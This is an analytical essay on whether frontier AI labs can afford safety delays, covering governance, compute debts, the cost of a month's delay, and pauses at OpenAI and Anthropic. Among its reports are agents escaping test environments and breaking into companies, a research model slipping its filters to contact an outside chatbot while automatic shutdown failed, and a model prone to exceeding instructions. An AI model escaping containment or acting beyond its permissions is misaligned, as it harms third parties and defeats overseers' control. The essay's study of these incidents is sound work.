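| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect most of the company's board, which appoints the chief executive, so they could in principle replace Anthropic's leadership. In October 2026 the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*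 (2026) that the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

The founders' single share elects the remaining directors and decides almost everything else that goes to a shareholder vote. New share issues can't dilute it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, so outside investors gain real influence only when the founders are divided. The share lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

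According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. Employees as a group therefore have some say in who governs the company, which is unusual. But one vote among thousands has little effect, and employees could help overrule cautious trustees as easily as reckless ones.

Anthropic told public investors that they would generally not affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Shareholders who want more speed therefore can't remove the chief executive, and the trustees, who can, gain nothing from speed. So the part of the structural objection's fourth premise that says leaders who choose caution lose their posts doesn't hold at Anthropic.

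Weak shareholder rights hardly seemed to deter investors from buying Anthropic's stock. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The company itself sold all but 24 million of them. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the stock closed at just over $97 the next day. Any discount for weak shareholder rights was too small to prevent a successful sale.

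### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's leaders have much less freedom from their suppliers. Published totals for the company's commitments to buy or lease computing power range from about $417 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they include different things.

The lowest estimate of Anthropic's compute commitments comes from Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, who reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542–567 billion. Anthropic also has contracts to buy cloud computing, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put at $475 billion or more. Kahn put the total including leased chips at up to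 $750 billion. Mowshowitz's figure was roughly $800 billion.

These were estimates because Anthropic had left the total blank in October. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) pointed out that the categories in the prospectus overlap and can't simply be added. On 2 November the company gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Its two main parts are probably the $417 billion in leases and the $475 billion in cloud purchases, which together come close to that figure. Eight days later the total rose to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150–175 billion of estimated payments outside the November total.

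Most of this is recent. On Global Data Center Hub's figures, the company's fixed purchases and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on 31 December 2025. By the end of June 2026 they had reached $587 billion, before any allowance for overlap. Forlini dated the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right given the much lower total at that date.

Anthropic's financial slack depends more on when its computing payments fall due than on their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, it would not cover the coming year's computing commitments, let alone salaries. The commitments then average about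 $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Kahn reported that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it had to expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

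Those three suppliers also own stakes in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned that they might put their own computing needs first. Forlini reported further deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, whose owner Elon Musk also runs the rival lab xAI. Google's non-voting shares give it almost no say in whether Anthropic delays a model, but Anthropic would still owe Google $121.3 billion if it delayed one.

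Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab that buys too little computing power loses customers to rivals, while one that buys too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic left a margin for bad luck by planning around a pessimistic case, near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts. Leaders could instead use that margin to act more cautiously. But Anthropic's commitments have grown perhaps eightfold since he spoke, so the margin may be thinner now.

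### The price of a month's delay

Suppose a lab's revenue grows by 45 per cent a quarter, which was Mowshowitz's estimate for Anthropic's third quarter. That is about 13.2 per cent a month (1.45^(1/3) ≈ 1.132). If a safety measure delays this growth by one month, the lab earns in each later month what it would otherwise have earned the month before, which is about 12 per cent less (1/1.132 ≈ 0.883).

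More generally, if revenue grows at a rate *g* per quarter and the delay is *d* months, the loss is 1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*d*/3). A month's delay therefore costs a fast-growing lab much more than a slow-growing one.

| Growth per quarter | Half a month late | One month late | Three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| 45% | 6% | 12% | 31% |
| 144% | 14% | 26% | 59% |

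The last row shows Anthropic's growth in the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter accounts showed growth of 46.7 per cent, slightly above the estimate, and the monthly loss still rounds to 12 per cent.

Four more quarters of 45 per cent growth would bring Anthropic about $187 billion in revenue. A month's delay at the start would reduce that to $165 billion. The $22 billion difference is more than three times the company's September revenue, because the year would lose its last and largest month. Profit would fall by a larger proportion. Anthropic kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit in the third quarter, leaving out share-based pay and charitable charges, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that margin, if revenue fell by 12 per cent and costs did not, more than three-quarters of the profit would disappear.

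Two of this calculation's assumptions make delay look too expensive. The first is that growth stays at 45 per cent, though Anthropic expects it to decline. The second is that every later model also arrives a month late. If only one release slips and the next is on time, revenue can return to its old path. A third assumption, that no customer leaves for good, could make delay look less expensive than it is, because some customers might.

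The twelve per cent estimate also assumes that better models, rather than computing power, set the pace of growth. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded the computing power available to serve them. A company that can sell all its capacity with its old model loses little by delaying a new one for a month, apart from the higher price it might have charged. But growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, and Mowshowitz blamed this partly on unpopular Claude models and an impressive one from OpenAI. If he's right, customers respond to which company has the better model. Twelve per cent is a fair estimate for a delay to a lab's whole programme, but probably too high for one late release.

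Anthropic could survive a $22 billion loss. Nolan put its liquidity, including an available credit line, at $146.6 billion at the end of September, and the offering raised roughly $79 billion more before fees, so the loss would be about a tenth of the total. When Anthropic's leaders refuse another month of testing, then, a shortage of money is not a good explanation, although fear of losing their position might be.

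Anthropic can afford months of caution, and perhaps a year, but a longer halt would be harder to afford because it signed its contracts on the assumption that it would keep growing. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level until the end of 2030, the company would collect about $288 billion. With all of its reserves, it would have $514 billion, only $62 billion more than its computing commitments for the same period, and it would still have to pay four years of salaries and other costs and repay whatever it had borrowed. Customers would also probably not keep buying an ageing model for that long.

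### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff and investors

OpenAI is a good test of how much formal control matters, because its board once had almost all of it. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and when it created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control. Investors' profits were capped, and the directors owed their duty to the mission of safe and beneficial AI. Microsoft committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power but had no seat on the board.

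On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The board appointed another chief executive instead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had resigned in protest, and Microsoft then announced that it would hire him and Altman to run a new research group.

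On the Monday, staff published a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised everyone a job, and that the board had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman got his job back within five days of losing it. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it later gave up.

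OpenAI's investors could not outvote the board, and the directors had the legal power to keep Altman out. But using it would have left them in charge of a company with few employees, a hostile supplier of computing power and little hope of raising money. In this case, the company's dependence on staff, computing power and capital outweighed the board's formal control, and Altman was reinstated in less than a week.

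The episode supports the structural objection less well than people often suppose, partly because it was not clearly a dispute about safety. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had misinformed the board on several matters, including the company's safety processes. The board also explained its decision very badly, and it might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had told them what it objected to.

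The employees' threat to leave did more than anything else to bring Altman back, and the board would have been much harder to move if they had been on its side. But they wanted what the investors wanted, and many stood to make a great deal of money from the share sale. Their letter is good evidence that staff can defeat a board when investors agree with them, but poor evidence that they could defeat the investors.

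### OpenAI's restructuring and its need for money

Investors can exert control over a lab without a board seat by attaching conditions to their funding, and OpenAI's investors used such conditions to press it to restructure. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could be halved if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

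OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can stop a release.

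Those formal powers over safety are stronger than any in Delaware's general law for public benefit corporations. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, and the previous board was formally powerful too. Whether a committee could stop an important release would depend on who supported it, as it did in 2023.

OpenAI also needs investors' goodwill more urgently than Anthropic does. In August 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, while OpenAI's losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September the company ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). It gave up little by doing so, since 2027 was already the likelier date.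 In November Brockman still expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. The company had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. OpenAI's leaders don't face a daily share price while the company is private, but as long as it loses money they have to keep persuading investors to fund another year, and even investors without a vote can refuse.

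### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's listed parent, and has no outside investors of its own. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes through special shares. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so it could absorb the cost of delaying a model more easily than either rival. But DeepMind's leaders don't control that money. They spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and the talks ended in 2021 without their getting it. An insider who wants to delay a model has to worry more about whether executives responsible for search, phones and cloud computing will accept the delay than about whether the lab can afford it.

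### Pressure without votes

Anthropic's defenders can reasonably answer the structural objection by arguing that founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes and more than $200 billion within reach are free to be as careful as they like. They have already accepted some commercial losses on principle. The company refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Leaders whom shareholders could dismiss might have given in. But the same leaders have also rewritten the company's safety policy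 more than once, so their control allows them to be careful but does not ensure that they will be.

Customers, recruits and the share price put pressure on a company even without a vote. Customers have the most direct effect. A bank can move its programmers to another lab's model, whatever share of the votes the founders hold. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million, which suggests that rivals' prices were already limiting what it could charge.

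The share price affects recruitment because labs pay researchers partly in shares, and an offer is worth less to an applicant who expects the price to fall. It also affects existing staff. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, so the value of most of their holding still depended on the later price. An insider who asks for a three-month delay is therefore also asking colleagues to risk some of their own money. But recruitment can also favour caution, because some researchers would rather work for a careful lab and might leave a company that lost its reputation for care.

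Executives hold even larger stakes. On 27 November, eight days after trading began, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, exercised options at $1.30 a share and sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that he kept options on another 11.1 million shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $11 million to their value before tax. This gives him a personal interest in the growth that investors expect, though there is nothing improper in it.

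Founders who plan to give away most of their shares still have a financial interest in the share price. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. At the offer price, the pledges total about $112 billion, so a 10 per cent fall in the share price would take about $11 billion from the causes they mean to support. A founder who wanted nothing for himself could still believe that a delay would leave less money for those causes.

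None of these pressures can force the founders to hurry the way a hostile majority of shareholders could. If the share price falls by a fifth after a delay, the founders keep their votes and the company keeps its cash. The founders can decide that a safer model is worth the loss. An insider has to convince only a few people, and shareholders cannot dismiss them for agreeing. At OpenAI, an insider would also have to convince the company's leaders that the next investors will still put in money.

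## What happened when labs slowed down or held models back

Several labs have slowed their training or kept a finished model from the public, and what happened to them afterward is the best available test of the claim that rivals overtake any lab that slows down. A lab that withholds a finished model gives up sales, but its engineers can still use the model to build the next one. Halting training sets a lab back more because it also delays the next model.

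### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but Google didn't open its first general chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023. *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (Kruppa and Schechner, 2023) reported that executives had turned down two engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who wanted to offer the technology more widely. The executives said it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had a reputation and a very profitable search engine to protect, so safety was probably only part of the reason.

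The caution of Google's executives seems to have satisfied neither the staff who wanted more speed nor those who wanted more care. De Freitas and Shazeer, who were in the first group, left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and wanted more care, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

OpenAI took the lead in consumer chatbots, and Google needed about three years to catch up. Rushing also hurt Google. In February 2023, its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for the hurriedly announced Bard contained a factual mistake. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 led several public rankings, and Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response. Google funded its recovery with advertising profits, and a lab without such profits might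 not have caught up.

Anthropic had no such profits when it held back its first Claude model. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also wanted to avoid setting off a race. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The founders ran the company, and several of them had been safety researchers at OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence of what employees without executive power can do.

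Anthropic lost the chance to be first because of the delay. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, while hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude. Yet Anthropic survived, sold its models mainly to businesses, and by the summer of 2026 had overtaken OpenAI on revenue. The benefit to the world is less clear. If the aim was to prevent a race, the delay only postponed it for a few months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. This case is much better evidence that one company's caution is futile than that a cautious company declines.

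### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

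The restriction became a lasting arrangement. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It offered Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, only to organisations that applied. The public waited up to seven months for a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld, and still can't use all of its abilities.

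Customers did not leave Anthropic in the meantime. The quarter in which it grew 144 per cent began just before the announcement. Sales might have grown faster if Mythos had been on general sale and Anthropic had found the computing power to serve more customers. A restricted release also does little to disrupt a lab's research, and Anthropic's engineers could keep working with the model while outsiders waited. The case therefore shows that a lab can forgo some sales, but not that it can stop building models.

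Anthropic announced the restriction as a company decision, based on its staff's tests of what the model could do. Those tests were a real contribution, but other competent testers would probably have led to the same outcome, because a model's ability to break into old software is hard to miss.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, usually after one of its models had behaved in ways that alarmed it. In July, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. A day after publishing this account, it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including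 the AI platform Hugging Face.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a larger slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that those rules had committed OpenAI to a pause at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

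OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no sum on them. It did estimate that new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass the added cost on to customers. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *Slamming on the Brakes, OpenAI Suspends Frontier Training for Two Weeks*).

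OpenAI was under financial and competitive pressure when it slowed down. Liu reported that its revenue rose 18 per cent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. If a two-week delay could ruin a lab that was already losing ground, it would probably have ruined OpenAI in August. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

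OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the pause. By 11 September demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Astra was close to release when the pause began, so its success doesn't show that the pause did the company no harm. The pause delayed some later model by two weeks, and customers can't see that delay.

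The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the run and planned to retrain that model from scratch.

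This pause lasted eleven days and affected only internal research. ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026), so the company lost no sales directly. OpenAI did gain safeguards from the delay. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

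On 28 September, in the middle of this pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company did so because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. By mid-November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

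### The part that OpenAI's staff played

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which employees' objections preceded a lab's decision to hold back a model, but it's unclear how much those employees mattered. OpenAI was under scrutiny for several break-ins, its training was already at a standstill, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so its leaders had their own reasons to listen. Still, someone had to notice and report before release that the more capable model was also more inclined to exceed its instructions.

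Formally, OpenAI's leaders decide such matters. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the safety rules OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI announced the August pause in the company's name, without saying whether the senior group recommended it or the leaders thought of it themselves.

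However, the August announcement gave some employees direct authority. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An employee who does this stops one run, perhaps for a few hours, and doesn't need to persuade the chief executive first. In September, faulty equipment kept the run from being stopped sooner, and there is no sign that anyone hesitated because of competition.

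Most of these decisions followed an incident, so they test insiders' influence under favorable conditions. After a break-in, customers and investors expect a company to react, and it may lose less goodwill by pausing than by carrying on. A researcher who asks for the same two-week pause because of a danger nobody has yet seen has less leverage.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has since delayed a model without an incident prompting it, if its chief executive's account is accurate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Dario Amodei published on 30 November, says Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the trained model against theft and improve its alignment (Amodei, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,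 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* also reported the delay (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay isn't over, so its effect on Anthropic isn't yet known. If growth stayed at 45 per cent a quarter, delaying the company's whole programme by six weeks would cost it about 16 per cent of its later revenue, according to the formula for the price of a delay. That is an upper estimate, because pretraining is only one stage and the company can improve its existing models in the meantime.

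For the same reason, outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay hurts a lab or suits its plans. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Liu reported that some people suspected OpenAI of using its August pause to cover for a training run that was going badly. Both suspicions are reasonable, though OpenAI's published changes to its monitoring and networks are hard to explain as a pretence.

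A third reader said that Anthropic had made other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. This roughly matches a September report in Beijing Business Today that, after its models broke out of test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. If the report is right, Anthropic was slowing some of its work only weeks after arguing that it needed no pause.

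Amodei announced the delay as a company decision. Researchers may have influenced it, since they are best placed to judge a model's alignment and security. But Amodei has worried publicly about these dangers for a decade, so an insider who raised the same concerns may not have had to do much to persuade him.

### How far apart the labs are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to compare these delays with the gap in capability between labs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched after its August pause, scored 169, a record at the time. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 11 November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174. Six days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly level with Fable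 5.2.

OpenAI therefore had the highest score when it paused in September, lost first place for about a week in November, and then shared it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra equal a little over four months of ordinary progress (5/14 × 12 ≈ 4.3). The same rate can be used to estimate roughly how many points each delay represents.

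| Delay | Length | Progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 1.6 points |
| A halt of six months | 6 months | 7 points |
| A halt of two years | 2 years | 28 points |

OpenAI's two pauses together come to about one point, while a single new release raised the record by five. A delay of a few weeks is small compared with the jumps that each release brings. The leading lab is often just the one that released a model most recently. A lab that releases its model six weeks late will look weak for those six weeks and may then look as strong as before.

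The table overstates the progress lost to a delay in one respect, because a lab that pauses reinforcement learning can still continue other research. But it could understate the loss if AI now does much of the work of building better AI, as both companies report, because progress lost early may compound. Fable 5.2 was also ahead of the trend, and at a faster pace each week of delay would mean more points lost.

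The more serious difficulty is that the two labs slowed down in the same season. OpenAI's pauses totaled 25 days, in addition to the hold on its largest run, and Anthropic's delay is at least 42 days. A reader of StanislavKrym's post likewise wrote that OpenAI had been slowed about as much as Anthropic proposed to be. The labs stayed level partly because neither used the other's delay to pull ahead. These cases are therefore poor evidence about a unilateral slowdown, in which one lab delays while its rivals continue at full speed. OpenAI's two-week August pause comes closest, since Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need for one.

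A lab that waited much longer would also face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by around three months on average, and in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Observers disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Axios reported in the summer that open-weight models were catching up, while a reader of StanislavKrym's post thought that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

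These gaps suggest how long a lab's caution can keep a dangerous ability out of public hands. Withholding a model for six weeks gives the world six weeks to prepare, provided no other developer is that close to matching it. If the lab waits a year, another developer will probably publish something similar in that time, perhaps in a form that nobody can withdraw. The seven months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 are near the point where holding back a model stops achieving much, at least if rivals don't hold theirs back too.

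All of these delays were much shorter than the ones the most worried people want. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replied to Amodei that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. These cases are no evidence that a lab could stop for years and keep its place. They do contradict the stronger version of the premise, that any lab that slows at all soon loses its position, because OpenAI slowed down twice in two months and was level with the leader six weeks later.

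### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Labs were finding that they could tolerate short delays, but during the same period they weakened their commitments to accept longer ones. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

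Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

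The latest version found on Anthropic's site, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps this structure. In an appendix, Anthropic sets out when it will still commit to a delay. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that had probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

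| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | Delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

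No row covers a close rival that is careless, the situation lab leaders say they fear most. Anthropic's explanation is nearly identical to the structural objection. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the first row, Anthropic applies the idea of slack directly by promising to use its lead for safety and to stop when the lead is gone. The best OpenAI and Anthropic models were level in November, so that promise would not have required any delay even if a model had crossed the threshold.

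In February, Anthropic gave no example of a cautious lab that had lost its place, and it wrote in the policy that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had been able to introduce the strictest safeguards it had needed so far on its own and "at reasonable costs". It did not expect this to be true of the next levels, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that the highest standard of security against theft was not currently possible and would probably need help from the government. Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could not use the tests to prove them safe, but the results were not enough to prove them dangerous either.

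So the company gave up its promise to avoid a disadvantage it foresaw, as formal models of races predict leaders will. Its forecast may have been right. Holding to a standard that no single company can meet would have meant halting indefinitely, which no lab has tried. Competition was one of several reasons given in the announcement, along with governments' failure to act and the weakness of the tests.

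In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that such promises from any lab were worthless. Their complaint has force, because a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the lab. However, since 2024 a footnote in the earlier policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

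Anthropic restricted Mythos six weeks after dropping the commitment and postponed its next model about nine months after dropping it, which suggests it was still willing to let safety interfere with business. In April it had also added a statement that it might pause in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover. The company can still choose to slow down, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so, and a later chief executive could choose differently without breaking any rule.

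### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

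To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has really done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and publicly admit the change. It must also remain more careful than the rival and publish information to support that claim. In theory, this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards merely because a rival is faster. Anthropic has promised to delay while it is ahead, but once a competitor catches up, it has promised to delay only if every close competitor can make a strong case for safety.

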